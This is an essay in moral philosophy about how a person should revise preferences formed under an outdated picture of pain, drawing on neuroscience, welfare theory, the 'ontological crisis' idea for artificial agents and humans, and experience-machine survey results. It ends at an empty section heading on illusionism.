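# Mechanism, Felt Experience and the Revision of Preferences Formed in Ignorance

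## What is being asked, and the ideas it needs

People want things for themselves and for one another with only a rough idea of what those things are. A parent can want a child to be happy without being able to say what happiness consists of. This usually does no harm. But ideas about the mind change, and people sometimes discover that something they care about consists of something unexpected, is really several things, or does not exist in the form they had supposed. Philosophers have asked whether and how people should revise their preferences after such discoveries. They have also asked whether someone who cares about another person's welfare should focus on how that person feels or on the processes inside them that produce the feeling.

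Ana has a friend who has had chronic pain since he injured a nerve in his leg, and she wants him to be free of it. She thinks of pain in the usual way, as an awful feeling in his leg that is worse on some days than on others. Then she learns from neuroscience that pain is a pattern of activity in nerve cells, much of it in the brain, and that its parts can occur separately. After an operation or on a drug, some patients report that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Her friend might become such a patient. Would that be what she wanted?

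Ana has two problems that are easy to confuse. The first is whether to judge how well her friend is doing by felt experience, meaning what it is like to be in his state, or by mechanism, meaning the physical or computational process in his mind that produces his feelings, wants and choices. The second is what to do about her own preference. She expressed it using the word "pain", which turns out to cover more than one thing. She could restate the preference in the new terms, rebuild it from whatever moved her in the first place, replace it with another, or leave it alone.

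Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. Even if felt experience is all that matters to welfare, Ana still has to work out which of the experiences she used to lump together are the ones she wanted gone. And even a perfect rule for translating old preferences into new terms would only restate her own preference, which might be a poor guide to how her friend is doing.

### What Ana learns about pain

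Her old idea of pain was less simple than it looked, because ordinary talk about pain contains two conflicting ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* separates them. The first is that a pain is something in a body part, so it can be in the thigh, throb, and come back after a run. The second is that a pain is an experience and exists only while somebody feels it. If pain were a condition of the thigh, such as damaged tissue, then a man with excruciating feelings and a healthy thigh would have no pain, and a man with a damaged thigh and a perfect anaesthetic would be in pain without feeling anything. Hardly anyone accepts either result, so people usually favour the second idea.

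The International Association for the Study of Pain's 1979 definition describes pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience. A note to the definition adds that activity in the nerve pathways that respond to injury is not itself pain. The philosopher Saul Kripke went further and argued that whatever feels exactly like pain is pain. Unlike an apple on a table, pain cannot differ from how it appears.

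If Kripke is right, what Ana learned about nerve cells need not trouble her much, because she wanted a feeling gone and she still knows which feeling. Her discovery that the feeling has parts is the more serious problem.

The philosopher Adam Shriver explains that pain signals travel up from the spinal cord and split into at least two pathways. The sensory pathway seems to handle where the pain is, how strong it is, and whether it burns or cuts. The affective pathway underlies how unpleasant the pain is and how much the person wants to get away from it. Surgery and drugs can act on the affective pathway and largely spare the sensory one. When surgeons destroy the anterior cingulate cortex, a region toward the front of the brain, chronic pain patients suffer less but can still judge how intense their pain is.

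Oswell, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits*, start from that finding and look in mice for the cells responsible. On a hotplate at 50°C, a mouse pulls its paw back and begins to lick it about a second later. A small dose of morphine lengthened this delay to about seven seconds. When the team knocked out the gene for morphine's receptor in the anterior cingulate and left it intact elsewhere, morphine's effect on the delay disappeared. Mice cannot report what they feel, so the experiment shows a split in behaviour, and inferring a split in experience depends on the evidence from human patients. The team also built a gene therapy aimed at these cells, which Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy 'switch' may offer non-addictive pain relief* (2026) presents as an off switch for pain that spares normal sensation. The evidence for the therapy is still from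 mice.

People who have had a lobotomy or taken morphine still react to a pinprick in the usual way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They have stopped minding their chronic pain, though they probably still feel its unpleasantness. By contrast, people with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, identify a burn or a pinprick as painful but show no distress. In *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, the philosopher Nikola Grahek concludes that asymbolia is the only clear-cut case of pain without unpleasantness, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. The evidence is thin, because only a handful of case reports exist, some of the patients also had trouble with language, and two of them insisted that the pinprick did not hurt.

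Even so, Ana's one word now seems to cover three things: a sensation with a location and an intensity, the unpleasantness of that sensation, and minding it. She had never had to choose among them, because they occurred together in everyone she knew.

In 1978, Daniel Dennett drew the harsher conclusion that the ordinary concept of pain contradicts itself, so nothing in the world fits it. He argued that common sense holds both that pain is essentially awful and that nobody can be wrong about their own pain. A clear-headed patient who sincerely reports a pain that is not awful cannot fit both rules. Critics have replied that we can change "essentially awful" to "normally awful" and lose very little, or that the strict rules were never part of the ordinary concept. The critics seem to be right, since people who hear the full details of these cases do not usually conclude that there are no pains.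 The dispute matters to Ana because, if Dennett is right, she has been wanting her friend to be free of something nobody has ever had, although he is plainly going through something. If the critics are right, her concept was usable but needs amending.

### Welfare and preference

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it, which is different from how good the person is or how useful they are to others. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in, and two of their theories are directly relevant to Ana's friend.

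Hedonism holds that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Money, friendship and knowledge count only through the feelings they bring. The theory fits Ana's first thoughts, since it makes her friend's pain bad for him in itself and not merely as a sign of injury. Economists once held a similar view of motivation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they largely agreed that people decide by looking for pleasure, and they used "utility" for the amount of it. But hedonism needs a theory of pain before it can guide anybody, because it is unclear what a hedonist should make of the patient who is still in pain and does not mind. A hedonist who counts sensations will judge him as badly off as before, while one who counts unpleasantness will want to know whether that has gone too. Shriver thinks the unpleasantness is arguably what makes pain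 bad in itself.

On the preference-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they prefer. A preference is a comparison a person makes, as when Ana prefers X to Y. Most philosophers take X and Y to be propositions, such as "my friend is free of pain". To apply the theory, Ana has to know what her friend prefers, but she doesn't have to measure anyone's pleasure. If he would rather suffer than lose part of his brain, the operation goes against his preference, however calm he is afterwards. Few people hold that satisfying a preference always makes a life go better, since a man may want a drink without knowing that it contains poison. Defenders therefore tend to refine the theory, for instance by counting only the preferences a person would have if better informed. This brings back Ana's second problem, because someone then has to say how better information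 affects a preference.

### Utility functions and world-models

Decision theorists write preferences down as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state a number, higher for states the agent prefers. If *S* is the set of states and *u* is the function, then for any two states *x* and *y* in *S*:

*u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) exactly when the agent prefers *x* to *y*.

Older economics took the quantity of pleasure as basic and derived preference from it. Since the work of Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, theorists have started with preferences and constructed these utility numbers to fit them, so the numbers do not measure pleasure. To handle uncertainty, they assign each event a probability and rank acts by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford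 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out these parts of the standard theory.

Suppose Ana assigns a value of 1 to full relief for her friend and 0 to his pain as it is now. She is considering an operation after which he will still feel the pain but not mind it, and she finds this exactly as good as a drug that has a 70 percent chance of full relief and otherwise does nothing. The outcome of the operation then has a value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, but once they are set, her preferences determine the 0.7. Before Ana read any neuroscience, she could not have assigned this outcome a value, because she did not know about the state it would leave him in.

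A function needs a domain, the set of things it can take as input. The domain of *u* comes from the agent's world-model, or ontology, which is the set of things and states the agent uses to describe the world. Ana's world-model contained people who were in more or less pain, while a neuroscientist's might contain the firing rates of cells. Ana's old function assigns no number to a list of firing rates.

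She may be able to fill the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incomplete preferences by how one could complete them, and any of these possibilities could apply to her. Perhaps she already had an answer and will find it by thinking. Perhaps several answers would fit her old preference, with no basis in it for choosing among them. Or perhaps she cannot compare a sensation and the distress it causes on one scale at all.

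### Dai's diagnosis

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its new model of the world no longer contains the terms in which its old preferences were defined. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used the phrase for artificial agents and proposed a formal method for resolving such crises. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, argued that people face them too.

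Dai gives the example of a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world-model contains everyday objects, people and pets, and its utility function is defined over these. A prankster upgrades the world-model to particle physics. The utility function is written for objects with shapes and colours, so it returns an error when given particles, and the robot crashes.

Dai describes people's everyday world-models as much like the robot's. They contain Self, Other People and Dumb Matter as basic items. The amount of pain someone is in works like a tag on that person, and human preferences seem to take such tags as input, but physics contains no such tags. Selfishness has the same structure. A person can be selfish simply by treating whatever the model labels "self" differently from everything else, whereas a mind whose model held only particles would first need a detailed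 description of which particles it was made of. Dai therefore counts pain, pleasure and selfishness as instances of a single problem.

As far as Dai can tell, people don't crash because they keep their old world-model and their old preferences and add physics as a patch, a set of extra rules they use in limited circumstances to predict things better. Ana, for example, can learn which drug acts on which receptor, predict from it that her friend will feel better by evening, and still want what she always wanted, which is for the tag on him to read zero. She never has to decide which particle movements are pain, or which ones are Ana. Dai calls this arrangement clever. He offers no experiment in support, so this is a conjecture about how people think, but it fits the fact that people have learned a great deal of physics without changing their wants to match.

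One commenter wrote that learning apples consist of atoms causes no difficulty in eating them, and asked which crisis Dai meant. Dai replied that the post had already identified it, in selfishness and in pain and pleasure, and that the question came from a long interest in moral philosophy, not personal trouble. Another comment in the thread addresses the apple comparison more directly. It says that people can usually shrug about whether to call a marble carving of an apple an apple, but they cannot shrug when the doubtful word names something they care about, such as pain. A different sceptic asked for a case that causes real difficulty today and was given two questions in reply: when does a fetus begin to feel pain that matters morally, and do animals feel it? The sceptic had views on both and still saw no crisis. Dai responded that most people do not have to deal with the problem yet but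 eventually will.

The objection is right about apples, and it would be right about pain if feeling pain and minding it always went together. The patch works as long as new knowledge only improves Ana's predictions. It stops working when she learns of a state that her old tag doesn't cover, such as pain that the person feeling it does not mind. Ana's case suggests that the patch can already fail in a hospital, whereas Dai expected it to fail later, in a future where people have unfamiliar kinds of mind, run as huge numbers of copies, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries.

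A subtler comment under the post argues that Ana's old preferences were connected to the world all along. The world produces her picture of it by some process *m*, and her picture produces her verdict by *u*, so *u*(*m*(*w*)) gives a verdict on any state *w* of the world. On this view, the problem arises only later, when she sees how the chain works and dislikes some of what it does. A reply in the thread asked what *m* could be, given that it has to accept every state the world might be in. The example of Ana's friend after the operation shows why that is a fair question. If she met him smiling, her picture might be "free of pain". If he first mentioned that his leg hurt as much as ever, it would not be. The chain gives two outputs for the same condition of his brain, and nothing in it determines which is correct.

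Dai's later post, *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, adds that human preferences have gaps even in the terms of the old world-model. Dai's own apparent utility function returns "I don't know" when comparing outcomes that involve unimaginably large numbers of people, so anyone trying to translate such a function would be starting from an incomplete one.

Dai also thinks there may be no good translation. People dislike moral arbitrariness, so they will want a principled method, but their world-models are a hodgepodge put together by evolution and may not allow one. One commenter thought the more likely problem was that far too many translations would pass if the only requirement were that the robot keep collecting coins in its old surroundings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of artificial agents, is more hopeful and uses the word "rescue" for continuing to value a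 thing after learning what it consists of.

Loss of faith in God is a common example of a human ontological crisis, but Dai doubts that it is much of one, because a world of Self, Other People and Dumb Matter is the believer's world without gods and looks nothing like a world of particles. A commenter answered that it is far harder to discover that something one values is not real than to discover that it is not fundamental. Ana has discovered that pain is not fundamental if it is a pattern in nerve cells, or that it is not real if Dennett was right about the concept.

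## Whether preferences are about the world or about feelings

Whether Ana has lost anything through these discoveries depends on what her preference was about. She may have wanted something to be true of her friend, or she may have wanted to feel the relief of believing that he is no longer suffering. If she wanted the relief, the neuroscience of his pain hardly matters to her preference, because she can feel relieved whatever pain turns out to be.

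On the world-state view, she wanted something to be true of her friend. Alexandra Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, gives the exact condition. For any person and any statement *p*:

the person's preference that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p*.

A preference that *p* can be satisfied without the person knowing that *p* is true or feeling fulfilled. Suppose Ana wants her friend to recover from a painful illness. If he hides his pain to spare her, she will feel relieved even though her preference is unsatisfied. If he moves abroad and recovers without telling her, her preference will be satisfied, but she will feel no relief.

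The condition allows *p* to be about a feeling. Someone who wants to enjoy dinner has a preference that only enjoyment will satisfy. So the world-state view is compatible with wanting feelings. Its opponents hold that people ultimately want only feelings of their own.

This question is hard to settle because feelings accompany nearly every preference. Ana's preference is about her friend's pain. One of its causes may be the wince of sympathy she felt when she saw him on the stairs, and she will feel relief if she hears that he has recovered. These feelings don't show that her preference was for a feeling. Several of the arguments below mistakenly infer what a preference is about from what causes it or what its satisfaction feels like.

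### The pill and the truck

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible and that he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that they would be far more fun than the work. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one. Laid out in steps, his argument is:

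1. If he wanted to make discoveries only for the joy, he would choose whichever option gave him more joy.
2. The pill would give him more joy than the research.
3. Knowing this, he chooses the research.
4. So he wants something from discovery besides the joy.

Stock himself had insisted on the second premise. One commenter under the post doubted it, because someone filled with the joy of achievement would look for the achievement and find none. A stronger pill could also supply a false memory of the achievement, but Yudkowsky would presumably refuse that too, since he rejects life in a simulated world even with a pill to make him forget that it is simulated.

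Another commenter disputed the conclusion, arguing that if Yudkowsky values discovery and other people don't, then valuing it must make him happy, so happiness is the final reason. The commenter conceded that this was true by definition and not by evidence. Under that definition, someone who turns down the greater joy is still pursuing happiness, so the claim no longer conflicts with anything Yudkowsky said.

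Yudkowsky's own position is fairly moderate. He sees no value in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody will ever look. He thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only if somebody really makes it and enjoys making it. But he rejects the claim that enjoyment is the only thing that counts, and one good counterexample is enough to refute it.

His other argument, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), is against the view that people care only about their own states of mind. An imagined philosopher holds this view and claims that a mother who helps her son really wants the happiness of believing that he is doing well. If so, she would be indifferent between two futures in which her own states of mind were the same, and would steer toward futures in which she was happy. But a mother who pushes her son out of the path of a truck and is killed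 has steered toward a future in which she has no states of mind at all. If people sometimes make that choice knowingly, some people care about more than their own minds.

The philosopher replies that she still acted on a feeling, the importance she attached to the decision. Yudkowsky calls this a type error, a programmer's term for putting one kind of thing where another kind belongs. The philosopher is defending a claim about outcomes with a remark about actions. Outcomes have utility, while actions have expected utility. In Yudkowsky's example, a sister with pneumonia has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. If her living has a utility of 1 and her dying 0, giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The pull a person feels toward giving the drug corresponds, at most, to the 0.9, which is the expected utility of the action. That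 feeling doesn't settle whether the outcomes the person valued were states of the sister or states of the person's own mind.

He could better reply that the mother might be acting on a feeling she imagines having later. If she knows that she is about to die, this can't be the joy of seeing her son safe, but it could be the grief and guilt of having let him die, which she would give her life to avoid. The truck case doesn't rule this out. We can test it by adding a pill like Yudkowsky's, which she can take if she stays on the pavement and which will convince her for the rest of her life that her son is alive and well. A mother who only wanted to avoid grief and guilt should stay where she is and take the pill. It is hard to believe that many mothers would.

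A mother may well be moved to act by how terrible it is to picture her son dead, rather than by any feeling she expects to have later. That would explain what causes her to act, but what she pictures is still her son. As Yudkowsky points out, anyone who aims at a future has to represent it, and the representation is not the thing represented, just as the word "snow" is not snow. To aim at her own state of mind, she would have to picture herself believing that her son was alive, and value that.

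A split-second leap may involve no weighing of outcomes, and if so it is poor evidence of any preference. A mother who goes without treatment for months so that her son can be treated would be better support for the same point.

### The case for feelings

One commenter in an online discussion of ontological crises offered a more careful version of the opposing view, as a guess about how minds work. The commenter suggested that the real core values are feelings, such as being loved and not despised, or safe and not threatened. On this account, parts of the mind compute these feelings from patterns in what a person sees and hears. An infant, for example, has an inborn drive to make its caregivers smile, and its simple smile-detector develops over the years into an elaborate sense of what being loved involves. People build world-models to predict how to get more of these feelings. Most changes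 to a world-model don't affect how the mind computes the feelings, so most ontological crises leave the core values unchanged. The commenter allowed an exception for people who examine their own minds so closely that they begin to question the assumptions the detectors rely on.

If this is right, Dai's problem is minor for humans. Ana's distress at her friend's limp and her pleasure at his smile depend on what she sees, so a lecture on nerve pathways doesn't stop either. The account also explains why people who learn physics don't crash as Dai's robot does.

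Most of the commenter's argument concerns where preferences come from. Feelings can train a person to want things that are not feelings. A woman may have gone into medicine because praise felt good, but now want her patients to live whether or not anyone praises her. The commenter also guessed that the mind must shield its detectors from argument, because it would be dangerous to talk yourself into believing that people loved you while they were planning to kill you. That danger is a reason to care about the plan itself, and someone who discovered it would hardly be content just to feel loved again.

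A defender of the view that preferences are about feelings can answer that the discovery hurts, and that the person only wants the hurt to stop. Rebutting this requires cases where people choose in advance, knowing they will never find out.

### The experience machine

The best-known case of this kind is Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Neuropsychologists float a person in a tank and stimulate his brain so that he seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years he comes out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences from a large library, and while inside he believes that it is all really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse. He thought they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and somebody who floats in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. They may also want contact with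 something deeper than a man-made world. He then imagined machines that would meet these objections, including one that would turn people into the sort of person they wished to be and one that would produce any result in the world that they would have produced themselves. He suspected that people would still object, because they want to live their own lives.

In 1989 Nozick returned to the subject and made the choice permanent. He also asked whether parents would wish their child a life full of satisfactions that all rested on deceptions the child would never detect. Critics would only pretend to admire the child's work, a partner would have secret affairs, and the child's own children would hide their loathing. A man deceived in this way enjoys his marriage because he believes it is sound. His pleasure depends on a belief about the world, and he wants that belief to be true.

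Nozick wrote that connection to reality matters whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it matters, so he was not defending the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare. The experience machine is a problem for preference theories as well as for hedonism. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes, a minority of people want to plug in, and a theory that measures welfare by satisfied preferences implies that plugging in would be good for them. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions the common opinion that the case is a problem only for hedonists.

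For decades, philosophers treated people's expected refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine as a decisive argument against hedonism. Surveys later did find this refusal. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of 79, or 84 percent, said they would rather live in reality. But some of their reasons did not count against hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused were disregarding the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would not work properly. Another 9 percent gave reasons that a hedonist could also give, such as that coming out every two years would be depressing.

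Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine, and asked whether they wanted to be unplugged. When he told them nothing about their real life, 54 percent chose reality. That fell to 13 percent when they were really in a maximum security prison, and was 50 percent when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13 percent as the general result of the reversal, but that figure comes only from the prison version.) In another version, he added that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59 percent preferred to stay in the machine.

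If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, De Brigard's students should have left theirs in similar numbers. He concluded that people are attached to the life they have, real or not. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is how things already are. He still defends this view in his chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). But his study had only 24 students in each condition. Rowland also points out, in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), that reversing the story reverses the bias, because the machine is now the familiar option. Half the students were willing to give up everything they knew for a real life they had been told nothing about, which is surprising if reality doesn't matter to people.

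Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He asked students about a stranger, Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one permanently, and he will not remember choosing. The students were asked to ignore the effects on everyone else and say which option was best for Boris. Just under 55 percent chose the machine.

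Support for reality fell from 84 percent to about 45. Weijers tested several intermediate scenarios to find out why, and *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) uses the combined results of his experiments to divide up a total difference of 40 percentage points. Clearing away distractions in Nozick's story accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing Boris's past equally between the machine and reality for another 12. Only the last of these isolates the status quo. Choosing for a stranger may work partly in the same way, since people are less attached to a stranger's life than to their own. On these figures, status quo bias explains between 12 and 24 of the original 84 points, or between a seventh and a little under a third of the refusals. Even the 12 points are uncertain. In a 2011 run, 75 of 124 students chose the machine for Boris when his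 past was divided and 45 of 93 when it was not, a difference right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Some of this may not be a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith suggested that De Brigard's students were holding on to particular people and places, which is a sensible thing to do. Weijers (2018) took up this suggestion in *Experience Machine Experiments*, which reports two new surveys of Americans. In the first, the machine offered vastly more enjoyable experiences, including convincing company from improved copies of everyone the person liked. Of 140 people, 42 percent said they should accept. In the second, the person's family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and could no longer be reached. Of 101 people, 68 percent accepted.

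Weijers concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. But somebody who turns down a perfect copy of her sister because she wants her sister has a very ordinary preference about the world. The rise from 42 to 68 percent can't prove that people had this kind of preference in mind, because the second survey also described a lonelier life outside the machine, and a hedonist would expect that to make more people choose the machine.

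In a study by the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29 percent of participants accepted a short version of Nozick's machine and 53 percent accepted an "experience pill", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia's article argues that the two are not comparable, since the pill changes how people feel but leaves them in touch with the world. That seems right, because someone who takes the pill keeps her job and her real friends and feels better about them than the facts warrant. Still, the result bears on Yudkowsky's argument, because it suggests that many people would not share his horror of unearned joy.

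Rowland objects to all these designs because the machine usually offers more pleasure, so people who choose it may value reality but value pleasure more. This fits De Brigard's finding that many more people were willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. Rowland therefore rewrote the Boris story so that both lives would be equally happy and put it to 81 people online. Seventy-three said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

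The problem is that Boris now loses nothing by living in reality. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) point out in *Freebie Problem* that anyone less than completely certain that hedonism is true has a reason to choose the real life, just in case. Rowland also didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 said afterwards that it made no difference. Most of the others said that reality matters in itself, and their explanations are better evidence than the lopsided vote.

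Surveys like these can't settle what makes a life go well, but hedonism about welfare looks much stronger after them than it did before. The claim that people only ever want feelings doesn't. Even in Weijers's version, about 45 percent of students thought that a man would do best to give up a great deal of pleasure for a fact he would never notice. A hedonist can still say that pleasure secretly motivated those answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of this sort to Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000), on which pleasure governs how people form all their desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. The encyclopedia's article replies that the machine looks like a counterexample to that psychology, and that explaining it away requires appealing to unconscious desires that nobody has demonstrated. Even if Silverstein is right about how the desire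 to stay out forms, it may still be a desire for a real life.

### What the person never learns

The world-state view has its oddest consequences when someone's preference is satisfied or frustrated and that person never finds out. Brian Tomasik discusses two such cases in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013). In one, a friend takes a shower and leaves you alone for fifteen minutes with a diary marked private. You are certain that nobody will find out if you read it. Judged by the feelings it causes, reading it seems harmless, apart from what it might do to your habits or the friendship. On the world-state view, reading it frustrates your friend's preference that the diary stay unread. Tomasik pictures such preferences as invisible strings that people break when they go against the wishes of someone who is absent.

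In the other case, a dying grandfather tells you, and only you, that he wants his fortune to go to his favourite grandson. If you keep quiet, you will legally inherit part of it, which you would give to important charities. There are ordinary reasons to be honest, since lying tends to end badly and a society that respects dying wishes is better to live in. Tomasik asks whether anything else is wrong with keeping quiet. The grandfather died trusting you, so he can't suffer from the betrayal. But his wish was about where the money went, not what he would believe. Tomasik finds the question hard but leans toward saying that the wish still counts, partly because he wants his own preferences about the world carried out whether or not he is around to see it.

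These preferences are plainly frustrated, but it is much less obvious that the diarist or the grandfather is any worse off. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit raises this doubt by imagining that he meets a stranger with an illness believed to be fatal. Parfit feels for him and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is cured without Parfit ever knowing. Parfit's preference has been satisfied, but it would be strange to say that his own life has gone better as a result.

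Parfit's case counts against the theory that every satisfied preference adds to the welfare of whoever has it. It doesn't count against the satisfaction condition, because Parfit's preference was about the stranger, and the stranger is well. The theory has other problems. Tomasik points out that people have a limitless supply of preferences they never think about, such as not wanting an elephant to hold them upside down by its trunk, and it would be odd if satisfying each of these improved their lives. He also worries about double counting. If everyone cared about everyone else, helping one person would raise the welfare of the whole population, and most of the gain would go to people who felt no difference.

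Defenders of preference theories have therefore proposed limits on which preferences bear on welfare. Parfit considered counting only preferences about one's own life. This excludes the preference about the stranger but includes the diarist's, since what other people know of her private thoughts is part of her life. It also counts some unfelt failures. A man who wanted to be a good father has failed at something in his own life if his mistakes make his children's lives go badly, even if he never hears of it. But whether the grandfather's wish is about his own life could be argued either way, since it concerns his money and his grandson's future. The philosopher Mark Overvold drew a sharper line, counting only preferences for things that could be true only if the person existed at the time. That excludes whatever happens to the money after the grandfather dies.

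A stricter limit would count a preference only when the person believes that it has come true. This would solve the problem of the stranger and the elephant, but it would also imply that a deceived husband who believes his wife is faithful is as well off as a man whose wife is faithful, and that life in the experience machine is a good one. The limit returns to the view that only states of mind matter to welfare, which many people turned to preferences to avoid.

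These proposals limit what a preference may be about or specify what its holder must believe. Zinke's paper raises a separate problem about where preferences come from. A preference is satisfied when it matches the facts, so one can achieve satisfaction by changing either the facts or the preference. Sometimes changing the preference seems right, as when parents steer a daughter who cannot sing away from her dream of pop stardom. But Zinke imagines a machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference a person has and creates intense new ones for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person will passionately want it to be even. The machine gives everyone in it as much satisfaction as possible without changing the outside world.

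A natural repair is to satisfy the preferences people already have and change them only when they cannot be satisfied. Zinke thinks this gives the right answers but cannot find a reason for it within a theory that values only satisfied preferences. The reason seems to lie in autonomy, in people deciding for themselves what they want. Ana would have no use for a machine that could make her delighted that her friend is in pain.

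Peter Singer, for many years the best-known defender of preference utilitarianism, eventually gave it up. His earlier position explained why killing someone painlessly and without warning is wrong. The victim wanted to go on living, and the killing frustrates that preference even though the victim never knows. Tomasik reports that Singer later said in a podcast interview that he is now closer to the hedonism of the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. On this view only conscious experience matters in itself, though such experience includes much more than raw pleasure and pain.

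The change frees Singer from the problems of Parfit's stranger and Zinke's machine. But he now has to explain what is wrong with reading the diary by pointing to trust, habit and the risk of discovery, and these reasons weaken as the secret becomes safer. He and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have also proposed an explanation for why people rank a real life above a deceived one that feels exactly the same. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, they argue that the real life does some good for other people, and our moral approval of that affects our judgment of how well the life went for the person living it. This could explain some of the preference for a life spent writing real books or making real discoveries. It works less well for the husband whose wife deceives him, since he may have been just as kind to everyone as a man whose wife was faithful.

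## Judging another's welfare by mechanism or by felt experience

Anyone who agrees with Singer that only conscious experience matters in itself still has to find out what other people are experiencing. Ana cannot feel her friend's pain, but she can listen to him and watch his face, or look at a scan of his brain. Suppose he has the operation and tells her his leg no longer troubles him, but a scan still shows strong activity in the affective pathway, which normally goes with unpleasantness. Whether that should worry her depends on how she thinks the activity relates to the feeling.

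### Three claims about the mechanism

She may care about the mechanism only as evidence of the feeling. The scan then helps only if this kind of activity reliably accompanies unpleasantness. Unless her friend is pretending to feel better than he does, his own report is probably better evidence than the scan, since researchers learned what such activity accompanies largely by asking people how they felt.

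A bolder claim is that the mechanism and the feeling are the same thing, just as heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules. If so, it makes no sense to ask whether the right activity could occur without the unpleasantness. Ana could still misjudge whether her friend is suffering, because the scanner might show only part of the process that makes up unpleasantness. But if it showed the whole process, he would be suffering even if he told her he wasn't.

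Or she may believe that the mechanism matters morally whether or not he feels anything. Suppose part of his mind still aimed at escaping the injury and kept failing, but he experienced none of this. On this view, that could be bad for him even if he felt perfectly well.

People easily confuse these claims because all of them are reasons to look at the brain. But a scanner that predicted reports of pain perfectly would not prove that pain is brain activity, let alone that unfelt activity is bad. And if unpleasantness is a certain process, that process never occurs without unpleasantness. So anyone who thinks a mechanism can matter even when nothing is felt must have some other process in mind, usually desire.

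### The case for felt experience

When a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anaesthetic, the patient's brain may still enter states very close to pain. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, observes that if we are sure the patient feels nothing, we find these states curious and do little to prevent them. Similarly, we care much less about damaging a creature that we believe cannot feel.

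Kammerer rejects this way of thinking but explains its attraction well. Confident moral judgements are often mistaken. Most ancient Greeks apparently saw nothing intrinsically bad in slavery, and Kant thought masturbation was very bad. The judgement that pain is bad seems safe from this kind of error, because anyone in pain only has to pay attention to it to know that it is bad.

The idea behind this is that only what someone feels can matter to that person. A dent is not bad for a car, because a car has no point of view from which things could go badly. A brain process that nobody feels seems more like the dent than like a toothache, which someone does feel.

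Taken literally, the thought is too strong for anyone who believes that the deceived husband is worse off than he realises, since he never feels the deception. But he does feel other things, which suggests a more defensible version in which nothing can be good or bad for a being with no feelings at all. This version leaves open whether a being with feelings must feel everything that is good or bad for it.

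### The case for mechanism

People's reports of their feelings can be wrong or hard to interpret, and infants and mice cannot give reports. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) discusses a patient from a 1928 case report whose doctors pricked her left hand and asked whether it had hurt. She said that it did, but that she didn't know what it really was, and that maybe her heart hurt. Then she touched her chest.

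These difficulties are a reason to consult the mechanism, but only as evidence of what is felt. Anyone who wants to judge welfare by the mechanism itself has to argue that a feeling is nothing beyond the mechanism. Kammerer believes this because of the success of materialism, the view that minds consist entirely of ordinary physical processes.

Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, also argues that if feelings were an extra ingredient that only their owner could detect, no experiment could show which brain states had it. Researchers could only match brain states to reports and behaviour. Some philosophers who believe in the ingredient restrict it to humans, some restrict it to living organisms, and others extend it to fundamental particles. We couldn't trust our sympathies to track it either, because evolution could have shaped them only through the ingredient's physical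 correlates. Frankish compares this to an economic theory that locates the value of goods in a hidden essence with no reliable connection to what people will exchange for them.

That would be an awkward basis for ethics, but it could still be the right one, because something could be both very important and very hard to detect. The argument is more troubling for people who say both that feelings are private in this strong sense and that they know perfectly well when a dog is in pain.

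### Illusionism

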